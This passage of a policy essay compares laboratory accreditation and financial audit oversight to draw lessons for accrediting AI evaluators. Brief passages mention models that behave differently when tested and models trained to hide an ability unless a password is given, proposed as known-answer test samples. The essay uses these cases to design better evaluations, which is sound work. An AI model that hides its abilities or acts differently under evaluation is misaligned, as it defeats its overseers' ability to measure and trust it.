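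Other accreditation bodies then check the accreditation body, a process called peer evaluation. Foreign assessors visit its offices, join some of its laboratory inspections, and report to the members of an international recognition arrangement, who decide whether to keep accepting its work. Korea joined the arrangement for laboratories in 2000. In 2021, 964 Korean institutions depended on the outcome of a regular evaluation, and Kwon's *Kukpyowon Begins Evaluation for International Validity Certification of Domestic Test Reports* put the number of countries recognising their reports at 104.

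The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) used to run these arrangements for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran them for bodies that certify products and management systems. The two have merged, and Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) announced that it had taken over their work on 1 January 2026, with its own recognition arrangement. The principle is still "accredited once, accepted everywhere", in the words of UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body (*Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*).

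No higher authority oversees the accreditation bodies in this system, so they evaluate one another. Each has a good reason to be strict, because one lax member would lower the value of everybody's certificates, but also a reason to be lenient, because its peers will evaluate it in turn.

Europe and the United States organise their accreditation bodies differently. EU law requires each member state to appoint a single body, which may not make a profit or compete with the others. Germany's is DAkkS, and authorities across the EU must treat a DAkkS certificate as equivalent to one from their own country's body. The United States has several competing accreditors, some of them private, including A2LA, ANAB and the International Accreditation Service (IAS). IAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unites International Bodies and Builds Worldwide Trust* (2026) announces that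 IAS signed the new global arrangement when the arrangement launched. For some purposes, a government agency chooses among the accreditors. *Terms of Recognition for A2LA* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, records that NIST has recognised A2LA against ISO/IEC 17011 since 2007 for a programme that approves radio and telecommunications equipment.

If a country has only one accreditor, laboratories there can't shop around for a lenient one. But they also have no alternative if it is slow or employs nobody who understands a new field. That would matter for AI, because few accreditation bodies are likely to have many staff who know how to draw out a frontier model's abilities. Competing accreditors might enter the field sooner, but they depend on fees from the organisations they judge.

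### What an assessor looks for

The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026) describes a typical sequence. A laboratory applies, may have a preliminary assessment, and then has a full initial assessment. If it succeeds, the council returns for routine surveillance and renewal, and can also make non-routine assessments. The scheme uses technical assessors and specialist committees because someone who knows only quality paperwork could not tell whether a chemist was preparing samples properly.

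Assessors look first at impartiality. The laboratory has to identify anything that might bias its results, including commercial pressure, and show how it manages those risks. But ISO/IEC 17025 does not require the laboratory to be a third party. Kwon notes that Samsung Electronics and LG Chem have accredited laboratories. Under the same rule, an AI developer could in principle get its own testing team accredited, so anyone who wanted independent AI evaluators would have to require independence separately.

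The laboratory must also define the competence each job requires, keep training records, and authorise named people for particular tasks. An assessor will often ask a technician to carry out a test on the spot. This would suit AI evaluation, where an assessor could give a team an unfamiliar model and watch how the team searches for ways round the safeguards.

Method validation means showing that a test is fit for its purpose. A chemist who develops a new test for lead will try it on samples with known amounts of lead, repeat it on different days, and check whether other metals distort the reading. A laboratory that adopts an established method only has to show that it can achieve the expected performance. AI evaluators seldom have an established method to adopt. An evaluator who uses a set of hacking puzzles to judge whether a model could attack a power company would have to show that success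 at the puzzles predicts success in real attacks.

The laboratory must also state a result's measurement uncertainty where that matters to the user. "10.4 micrograms per litre, plus or minus 0.8" is more useful than "10.4" to someone deciding whether water exceeds a limit of 10. The laboratory is supposed to consider every significant source of uncertainty, including the instrument, the sampling and the person doing the work.

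A laboratory's measurements must be traceable, which means that an unbroken series of calibrations links them to an agreed reference. The laboratory checks its balance against weights that another laboratory has checked against better weights, and so on up to a national measurement institute. Two laboratories on different continents can therefore mean the same thing by a microgram. There is no agreed unit for an AI model's persuasiveness or its skill at cyberattacks. The British government has asked its measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), to lead a new Centre for AI Measurement. This is a sensible start, but physical measurement took generations to reach its present state.

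The accreditation covers only named tests. A typical certificate from A2LA accredits Tachyon Dynamics, a company in Virginia, for "Information Technology Testing", but the attached scope limits this to a list of coded tests, from a single US government publication, of how networking products perform. The certificate would give no assurance to a customer who wanted the company to look for security holes in a banking app. AI accreditation could benefit from the same precision. A hospital would learn far more from "accredited to measure error rates in medical transcription, in English, by this procedure" than from "accredited AI evaluator".

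### Sending everyone the same sample

An inspection shows that a laboratory is organised to get the right answer. To find out whether it does, accreditation bodies use proficiency testing. An organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories, collects the results and gives each laboratory a score:

z = (laboratory result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the test

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the true value. The organiser may base it on a measured amount of lead that it added to pure water, on an expert laboratory's result, or on the middle of all the participants' results. The standard deviation sets how much disagreement is tolerable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory, and any other score is a warning.

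Suppose that the water contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and the organiser sets the standard deviation at 1.0:

| Laboratory | Result (micrograms per litre) | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 | 0.4 | Satisfactory |
| B | 9.1 | −0.9 | Satisfactory |
| C | 12.3 | 2.3 | Warning |
| D | 6.5 | −3.5 | Unsatisfactory |

Laboratory D has to find out what went wrong, correct it and satisfy its accreditation body. Until then, its customers may believe their water has a third less lead than it really does.

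The verdicts depend heavily on the standard deviation the organiser chooses. With 2.0, D would have scored −1.75 and passed. A good organiser therefore sets the figure before seeing the results, based on how accurate they need to be. If the organiser used the spread of the results instead, a group of uniformly sloppy laboratories would all get good marks.

### Three institutes test one model

Something close to a proficiency test for AI took place in October and November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, each ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores. One test, GSM8K, has school mathematics problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, measures reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer,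 to see whether the model makes up an answer.

The exercise did not produce z-scores, but they are easy to calculate. Nobody knows the model's true score, so the table uses the middle result as the assigned value. It also assumes an arbitrary standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result (%) | z | SQuAD2.0 (%) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | −3.3 | 77.5 | 0 |
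| UK | 94.8 | 0 | 73.3 | −2.8 |
| US | 96.4 | 1.1 | 82.7 | 3.5 |

Singapore fails the mathematics test, and rightly, because an ordinary software fault had lowered the model's score by about six points. The three teams had used nearly the same approach, so they shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, almost identical to the American one. Without another team's score to compare with, Singapore might well have published 89.9 in good faith.

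The reading test is more troubling because the Americans fail it even though they made no mistake. They asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. If the purpose is to find out what a determined user can get a model to do, the American result is the best of the three. A proficiency test that treats the middle result as correct would therefore penalise the most thorough evaluator, and if accreditation depended on the score, evaluators would learn to limit their effort.

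The UK reported 73.3 plus or minus 0.4 and the US 82.7 plus or minus 0.3, so the gap is more than ten times the sum of the two margins of uncertainty. The margins evidently left out the choice of instructions, which affected the results far more than anything they included. An assessor applying ISO/IEC 17025 properly would object to this omission.

Chemists face a similar problem when they measure fat in food, because the result depends partly on the solvent. They usually prescribe a procedure and report the result as the fat content by that method. AI evaluators could also prescribe a procedure and get closely matching results, but those results might not measure what a criminal could do with the model, since a criminal would not follow the procedure.

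There may be a better way to set the assigned value. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. An organiser could send such a model to several evaluators without the password and see how much of the ability each one recovers. The organiser would know the right answer in advance, as it does when it adds lead to a water sample. This test would reward persistence, which scoring against a consensus penalises, but it would not prove that the evaluators could find abilities that had arisen naturally in a much larger model.

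The organiser must also make sure that everyone has the same sample. Llama was convenient because Meta lets others download it, but the institutes list the hardware, the hosting service and how much the model has been compressed among the details that can change results. If only the developer could run the model, the evaluators would have to trust the developer not to alter it between teams' tests.

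*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a 2025 exercise in which the institutes moved on to a harder subject, agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools. They tested agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. According to the UK AISI's account of the results, the highest rate of safe behaviour in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise on conversation. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it supports keeping scopes narrow, because an evaluator's skill at testing chatbots may be a poor guide to its skill at testing agents.

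### Cannabis laboratories and the customer who wants a higher number

Accreditation can establish that a laboratory can measure correctly, but it does much less to ensure that the laboratory reports what it measured, as seen in the legal US cannabis trade.

States that allow cannabis require growers to have it tested, and the growers choose and pay the laboratory. Shoppers tend to want the most THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, for their money, so shops stock products with high THC. Growers therefore send samples to several laboratories and use the best result. MJBizDaily's *Marijuana lab-testing analysis finds routine THC inflation, data manipulation* reports that most insiders admit to this in private. Kahn, a laboratory owner, told Cannabis Science and Technology (2025) that clients in Massachusetts had threatened to leave unless they got the potency figures a competitor was offering.

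Published data support this. Zoorob (2021) examined the THC levels that laboratories reported in Nevada and Washington State, and found that the number of products jumped at 20 per cent, a round number that helps to sell cannabis but has no botanical significance. If the measurements were honest, the number of products should change smoothly from one percentage to the next. In 2023 researchers in Colorado bought 23 samples from ten dispensaries and measured their THC independently. According to Cannabis Business Times, the labels on 70 per cent of the samples overstated the THC by at least 15 per cent.

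A larger Colorado study, CU Boulder's *Can weed labels be trusted?* (2025), reports that nearly half of the labels on cannabis flower were inaccurate, but 96 per cent of those on concentrates, such as oils and waxes, were accurate. Some of the errors may be innocent, because flower varies from bud to bud and oil is much more uniform. But innocent errors should fall in both directions, and most of the wrong labels on flower overstated THC. This variation also makes it easier for a grower to pick a sample high in THC, even when the laboratory is honest.

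Inflated potency results mostly cheat the customer, but lenient contamination tests can let through cannabis that makes people ill. Cannabis Science and Technology also describes growers who used the laboratories that passed their cannabis instead of dealing with problems such as mould.

Requiring accreditation did not end laboratory shopping. According to Leafly, California required its cannabis laboratories to get ISO accreditation by the end of 2019, while Oregon and Washington did not. C&EN's *Shopping for cannabis testing labs* (2024) found some degree of laboratory shopping in every state with a legal market. Some honest laboratories had lost patience with regulators and were suing their competitors.

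The likely explanation is that the laboratory usually knows when it is being checked. It expects the assessor's visit and can generally recognise a proficiency sample, so it can measure that sample carefully and still report generous results for paying customers. AI evaluators have the same problem with models that behave differently during tests. A regulator can avoid this problem in laboratories by buying products from shops and sending them, unlabelled, to a second laboratory, much as the Colorado researchers did. For AI, that would mean having another team repeat a sample of finished evaluations without warning.

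Publishing test results may also help. mg Magazine's *Laboratory Potency Inflation Erodes Trust and Credibility* reports that Zoorob's study found far less potency inflation in Washington, where anyone could see the test data, than in Nevada, where only regulators and the businesses concerned could. But the two states differ in too many other ways for this to prove much. A more direct remedy is to stop growers from choosing and paying the laboratory, an idea economists have tested in a field experiment on auditors.

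### A regulator overrules the accreditors

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has recently shown that a regulator can use accreditation without being bound by it. Phones, routers and other electronic devices must pass tests at a laboratory that the FCC recognises before anyone can sell them in the United States. For years, accreditation by an approved body was the main qualification for recognition, and many of the recognised laboratories were in China.

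In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories under the ownership, control or direction of certain "prohibited entities", including foreign adversaries. The ban also covers the bodies that certify equipment and those that accredit laboratories (Cooley, *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs*, 2025). The FCC (2025) opened its first proceedings on 8 September, the day the rules took effect, and by the end of that month had named 15 companies with ties to the Chinese government. The FCC had recognised one target, a unit of a Chinese state research academy, as recently as July 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’* (2026) reported four withdrawals in February 2026. By 30 April the FCC (2026) had withdrawn or refused recognition in 23 cases.

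None of this required the FCC to show that a laboratory had measured anything wrongly. An accreditor checks whether a laboratory can do the test, but the FCC also has to consider whether a hostile government could order the laboratory to overlook something. The FCC was right to keep that judgement for itself, because a technical assessor has no means of making it. A critic could still fairly say that the agency was punishing competent laboratories for their nationality. A government that used accredited AI evaluators would need a similar power, and clear rules on when it could use it, since "national security" is an easy excuse for excluding foreign competitors.

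In June 2026, the FCC began proceedings against a recognised laboratory that had apparently submitted false results deliberately and repeatedly, by copying and pasting them between reports (FCC, 2026). If the allegation is correct, neither accreditation nor routine surveillance had prevented this. Rules that the FCC adopted in April should make such conduct easier to catch. Laboratories will have to disclose how many testing staff they have and where they work, which may expose a laboratory that issues more reports than its staff could produce. The FCC is also strengthening checks on products already on sale and creating a confidential channel for people in the industry to report violations (FCC, 2026).

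### Is AI evaluation settled enough to accredit?

The British government considered this question in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) and decided that it was mostly too early. It compared three ways to raise quality among firms that assess AI: registering or certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms themselves. It preferred to begin with the professionals.

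The roadmap's objections to accrediting firms and certifying processes are good ones. Firms offer such different services that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for them all, and there are few technical standards to accredit them against. Certifying a process could suggest a consensus that does not exist and discourage a firm from improving its method afterwards. It can also be slow: certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey that the roadmap cites.

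The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied professionalisation in 2025. Lara Groves, a senior researcher there, said in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* that the study found a professional assurance sector would help developers, and the organisations that use their systems, to demonstrate trustworthiness. Certifying people has an advantage in a fast-moving field, because a skilled evaluator can learn a new method faster than a standards committee can approve one. A profession can also expel members who cheat. But it can't give its members access to models, and a qualified person may still work for a firm with poor software and a strong interest in pleasing its clients.

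In June 2026 the government set up a consortium under BCS, the professional body for computing, for an initial term of one year. Its members include UKAS and the Ada Lovelace Institute. *One year on*, by techUK, a trade association that advises the consortium, reports that work is still under way on a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that evaluators need.

Accreditation has gone furthest with AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. This involves an extra step, because a company asks a certification body to check it against ISO/IEC 42001, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets out what certification bodies need for this work, including auditors who understand AI, and adds to an older standard for certifying management systems of any kind. BSI,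 the British standards body, was the first to complete the UKAS pilot, and ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that it also holds Dutch accreditation. The certificates show that a company has a system for managing risks, but a company with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous model.

Accreditors have also approved a few organisations that examine AI products:

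| Organisation | Accreditor | What the accreditation covers |
|---|---|---|
| BixeLab | NVLAP (US government) | Testing whether biometric systems work equally well for different groups of people |
| DEKRA | RvA (Netherlands) | Assessing remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation |
| NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab | ANAB (US) | Inspecting the safety of robots, vehicles and other physical AI systems |

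BixeLab's accreditation is the closest to ordinary laboratory accreditation. Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing* ties it to one published standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024. The test has a right answer because the laboratory knows whose face it has shown the system, so it can count the mistakes for each group. DEKRA (2026) announced its accreditation as the first of its kind under the EU's AI Act, but a member state must also designate a company before it can act as a notified body under that law.

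ANAB (2026) accredited NVIDIA's laboratory under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, and described the step as advancing independent assurance. But NVIDIA owns the laboratory, which inspects systems that other companies build with NVIDIA's safety products. Its staff may be skilled and fair, but they are poorly placed to tell a customer that the fault lies in NVIDIA's product, and the accreditation does not make them a third party.

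None of these accreditations covers the questions that worry people most about frontier models, such as whether a model could help make a biological weapon or would deceive its developer. The standards for testing are too new. The Korean research institute ETRI (2025) led work on a general specification for testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which was published in November 2025. A more relevant standard, on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), was still only a proposal in April 2026, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

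Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, announced a scheme in May 2026 to accredit firms that test generative AI applications. It has since launched the scheme and accredited a first group of firms. The scheme is separate from ISO/IEC 17025 but borrows its idea of a narrow scope. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check the specific testing services a firm claims to offer, along with its finances, capacity and track record. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation warns buyers that a test covers only the agreed risks at the time of testing, and that an accredited tester's work does not guarantee a safe system.

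There are serious reasons to wait. Buyers may ignore such warnings and treat any accredited firm as an authority on AI safety in general. The first accredited firms would also help write the standards that later ones have to meet, and could favour their own methods. In Singapore's scheme, the foundation also wants the testing industry to grow and offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, so it may be reluctant to embarrass the industry by removing a firm.

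Even so, the case for starting with narrow scopes is stronger. Much of what a laboratory assessor checks does not depend on a settled science of AI. Whatever method it uses, an evaluator can keep complete records, test its own software, disclose who pays it and state how uncertain its results are. Such checks might have caught Singapore's error on the mathematics test before anyone compared scores. To accommodate changing methods, DAkkS and other accreditation bodies also offer a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory that has shown it can validate methods adopt new versions within agreed limits without reapplying each time.

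It makes sense to begin by accrediting evaluators for tests whose correct answers can be known, such as measuring error rates in face recognition or recovering an ability deliberately hidden in a model. An accreditor could add other tests as evaluators show on shared samples that they can perform them. Accrediting anyone to declare a frontier model safe to release would be premature, because no one yet knows how to check whether such a declaration is correct.

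## How regulators oversee financial audit firms

A company that sells shares to the public must publish its accounts, and an outside auditor must give an opinion on them. Investors rely on the opinion because they can't go through the company's contracts and bank statements themselves. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, just as a cannabis grower chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its product. American audit firms mostly policed one another until 2002, when one of the five largest collapsed and Congress created a regulator to inspect audit firms.

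### Enron and the end of peer review

Enron, a Texan energy company, used partnerships that it kept off its books to hide debts and inflate profits. In November 2001 it admitted it had overstated its profits since 1997, and in December it went bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts every year. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work, so it risked losing a lot of income if it displeased Enron.

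Demetrios Logothetis, who now leads the American audit regulator, blames the way Andersen organised itself. He said that Andersen let the partner who signed each audit make the final decision on the accounting, according to *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (Ho, 2026). The firm's technical experts told the Enron partner the right treatment, and he ignored them. This account is true but leaves out the client's influence. In 2001 Andersen took one of those experts, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

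As the scandal broke, Andersen's staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June. Clients had already been leaving for months, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly. By then almost nothing remained of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people.

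Before Enron, the large firms reviewed each other's quality controls every three years in a programme run by their professional association. No large firm ever failed a review. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, which Andersen announced in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Deloitte may have been honest, but every large firm knew that another would soon review it, so it had the same reason to be lenient as accreditation bodies have.

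In June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed an even larger fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month, almost unanimously. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation with five board members and its own full-time inspectors. Only two of the board members may be accountants, so that the profession can't hold a majority.

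### Registration, inspection and discipline

A firm, whether American or foreign, must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a company whose shares trade publicly in the United States. The application covers the firm's clients, fees, accountants and disciplinary history. The board can refuse an application, but nearly all the scrutiny comes after registration. Nobody watches the applicant carry out an audit first, as an accreditation assessor would watch a chemist run a test.

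The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. Inspectors choose audits mainly by risk and add some at random. They review parts of each audit rather than the whole, concentrating on those where an error is most likely or would do the most damage, such as the client's revenue. They read the auditor's working papers to see what the auditor checked before signing.

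The next steps are private. The firm gets a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains. The board can change the findings, and once it approves a final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, to review the findings.

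The published part of the report describes deficiencies in particular audits but identifies the clients only by letters. An investor can read that the auditor never tested whether Issuer E's customers owed it money, but she can't tell whether she owns shares in Issuer E. Criticism of the firm's overall quality controls goes into a second part, which stays confidential unless the firm fails to satisfy the board within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix their problems, but it also prevents a company choosing an auditor from seeing what the regulator thinks of the firm's management. Certificate authorities, by contrast, have to explain their failures in public.

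The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from working on public-company audits, restrict a firm's activities, and revoke its registration. Its largest fine so far is the $25 million it imposed on KPMG's Dutch firm in 2024 after hundreds of staff cheated in training exams. By law, disciplinary hearings are secret until they end, unless both sides agree to open them. A firm that fights a case can therefore keep winning clients who don't know about it.

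The SEC appoints the board's members, approves its rules and budget, and can reduce or cancel its penalties. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory levy on public companies and on brokers and dealers. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the 2026 levy at $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million. Larger companies pay more, but thousands of companies share the levy and none contributes a large part of it. The audit firms pay only modest fees. A levy on frontier AI developers would also be compulsory, but so few companies would share it that each might feel entitled to a say in how the money was spent.

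The PCAOB has authority only over audits of public companies, brokers and dealers. This limit matters for AI because accounting firms would like to audit AI developers, and California partly exempts accountants from its requirements for AI auditors. PCAOB inspectors would not review those AI audits, even if they closely examined the same firm's financial audits.

### Rules on independence

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's rules try to limit the ties that mattered at Andersen:

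| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Banned services | An auditor may not keep its client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, do its actuarial work, run its internal audit, act as its manager, recruiter, broker or investment banker, or give it legal or unrelated expert services |
| Other services | The client's audit committee, made up of independent directors, must approve tax advice and other permitted work in advance |
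| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave after five years and stay away for five; other senior partners leave after seven and stay away for two |
| Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a company if the chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year |
| Money | Fees may not depend on the findings, and people working on an audit may not own shares in the client |
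| The regulator's chair | An accountant who chairs the PCAOB must have been out of practice for at least five years |

US rules require audit partners to rotate, but a company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Logothetis, who spent 40 years at EY and whose last client was Coca-Cola, told investors that EY had audited the company for 100 years. A new partner on such an audit inherits colleagues' past judgements and a client the firm badly wants to keep. In 2011 the PCAOB asked for views on requiring companies to change audit firms. The audit firms and their clients objected that a new auditor has to learn the business from scratch and is most likely to miss something in its first years. The House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid such a requirement, and the board dropped the idea. The European Union requires companies to change firms, normally after ten years, though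 countries can allow twenty if the company has put the work out to tender.

Under all of these rules, the company being audited still pays the auditor. The audit committee, rather than the chief executive, chooses the auditor, which helps, but the committee's members are still directors of the company. No American rule assigns auditors to companies at random.

Copying every rule in the table into AI law would be a mistake while evaluators are so small. An accounting firm with thousands of partners can replace a lead partner every five years. An AI evaluator may have only two or three people who could lead a review of a frontier model, and most of these organisations have done such work for less time than the five years a replaced leader would have to stay away. The ban on selling other services to the client would be much easier to adopt, and the fees Enron paid its auditor suggest that it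 matters more than rotation.

### What the inspection results show

The usual measure of a firm's performance is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency". This means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB published results for the six largest firms' 2025 inspections on 13 August 2026, and Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, set them beside earlier years:

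| Firm | 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) | 2025 (%) | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 | 14 | 5 | 64 |
| EY | 37 | 28 | 5 | 64 |
| KPMG | 26 | 20 | 13 | 64 |
| PwC | 18 | 16 | 9 | 64 |
| Big Four combined | 26 | 20 | 8 | 256 |
| BDO | 86 | 60 | 34 | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54 | 48 | 33 | 27 |

The PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024 across all the firms it inspected. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that eight mid-sized firms had problems in about half of their inspected audits.

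These rates are alarming for a mature profession, but a deficiency does not mean that a company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors usually cannot tell, because they see only the papers the auditor kept and what the company has published, as the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) explains. Sometimes the accounts do turn out to be wrong, as when one of BDO's clients corrected its financial statements in connection with the 2025 inspection. More often, the auditor did too little work to know whether its answer was right. The rates are also a poor measure of a firm's average audit, because inspectors deliberately look for difficult ones. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, adds that inspections do not fully assess a firm.

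The rate of deficiencies found in inspections of AI evaluators would need the same careful reading. If an inspector found that an evaluator had declared a model safe after too few attempts to break its safeguards, the model might still be safe. But the evaluator would not have had enough evidence to say so, and people who rely on the evaluation deserve to know that.

The cause of the sharp improvement in 2025 is disputed. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The article on CLS Blue Sky Blog is sceptical, and calculates that a fall as large as EY's would happen by chance only once in 6,000 times. It estimates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four to between 14 and 17 per cent, about double the 8 per cent that the PCAOB reported. It also notes that the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 dated Deloitte's and KPMG's 21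 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The article suggests that the board may have removed some findings after firms complained, but admits that this is speculation.

The calculation rules out chance, but the trend could still reflect better audits, gentler inspectors or a different choice of audits to inspect. The trend is also less informative than it looks because it starts in a bad year. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a Big Four rate of only 12 per cent in 2020, rising to 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in 2022. Compared with the earlier figures, 8 per cent is low but plausible. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would resolve much of the uncertainty, but the law keeps the drafts secret. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the firms' clients should ask to see them, since a firm is free to show its own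 draft to a client's audit committee.

### BF Borgers and five years of warnings

BF Borgers was based in a single-storey building outside Denver. By 2024 it had the eighth-most publicly traded clients of any American audit firm and about 50 staff, ten of them certified accountants, according to Foley in the Financial Times. Its best-known client was Trump Media & Technology Group.

The PCAOB inspected nine of the firm's audits in 2019 and found serious deficiencies in eight. When the inspectors returned in 2021, the firm had grown from 80 public clients to 168, and all ten of the audits they chose were deficient. All 11 audits they chose in 2022 were also deficient.

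The 2021 inspectors found clear reasons for this. One partner had been responsible for 147 audits in a year, or nearly three a week. Two people carried out the compulsory second review on about 96 per cent of the firm's audits, and the inspectors doubted that either knew enough to do it. The reviewers signed with the initials "DA" through a shared log-in that the partners under review could also use. The inspectors put all this in the confidential part of a report dated December 2022. The firm sent no written response to the draft and did not fix the problems in the 12 months it had, so the PCAOB published much of that part too, though investors had to wait at least a year to see it.

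The public part of the report had already shown that every inspected audit was deficient, yet companies kept using the firm. Many of them may have wanted a cheap signature more than an audit. A bad auditor loses business only if its clients, or their investors, care about quality and read the reports.

The SEC shut the firm down on 3 May 2024. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients had included the firm's work in more than 1,500 public filings, and the SEC found that at least three quarters of those filings contained work that broke the PCAOB's standards. According to the SEC (2024), staff had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million. Both accepted permanent bans from auditing public companies, without admitting or denying the findings.

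Canada's regulator inspected two of BF Borgers's audits in 2023 and made 19 significant findings. That November it ordered the firm to stop taking new Canadian clients and to accept an independent monitor. CPAB's *Canadian Public Accountability Board and BF Borgers CPA PC* (2024) records that the firm took on a new client anyway and produced no evidence that it had obeyed any of the orders. The regulator removed the firm from its register on 8 April 2024, less than a month before the SEC acted. It had an easier job than the SEC, with fewer than 50 affected clients, but it also used a better method. It set the firm specific tasks with deadlines of a few months and treated failure to complete them as grounds for removal. Google did much the same with the certificate authority Entrust.

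More than 170 American companies suddenly needed a new auditor. Thomson Reuters' *SEC issues staff statement to assist companies affected by permanent bar* reports that the SEC offered only limited extensions to those that missed their deadlines and told them to consider whether their old filings needed correcting. In *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024), Debevoise expected shareholders' lawyers to look for ways to sue the companies. If the PCAOB had forced BF Borgers to stop growing after the 2019 inspection, about half as many companies would have been in this position. When a gatekeeper lets a failing evaluator take on more work, removing that evaluator later causes more disruption.

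The penalties for individuals were uneven. CPA Practice Advisor's *Ex-BF Borgers Partner’s Bad Auditing Judgment Results in $15,000 Fine* describes a former partner who neglected risks she had identified herself and stayed on an audit longer than the rotation rules allow.

### How KPMG got the inspection list

The KPMG case was much more embarrassing for the PCAOB because the board's own staff leaked its inspection plans. In 2014 the board's inspectors had found serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits they examined, and the firm's leaders were desperate to improve the figure. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and he brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee, passed him more information and then joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and hoped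 for a job at KPMG, leaked the lists for the next two years.

The lists let KPMG review the listed audits and improve their working papers before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner who had learned of the latest list reported it. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed six people, including the head of its American audit practice.

In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for using the stolen information and, separately, for auditors' cheating on internal exams. The firm admitted the facts and had to hire a consultant to review its ethics controls. It kept its registration and could still take new clients. David Middendorf, who had been responsible for audit quality, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, Wada to nine months and Holder to eight. Courts later threw out the convictions of Middendorf and Wada, after an appeals court ruled in another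 case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws.

The Act's cooling-off period applies to auditors who go to work for a client, so it did not stop a PCAOB inspector from going straight to a firm he had been inspecting. AI has an even smaller pool of experts, who already move between developers, evaluators and government institutes. An AI gatekeeper that relies on surprise checks would need a cooling-off rule for its own staff, and should show the list of planned checks to as few people as possible.

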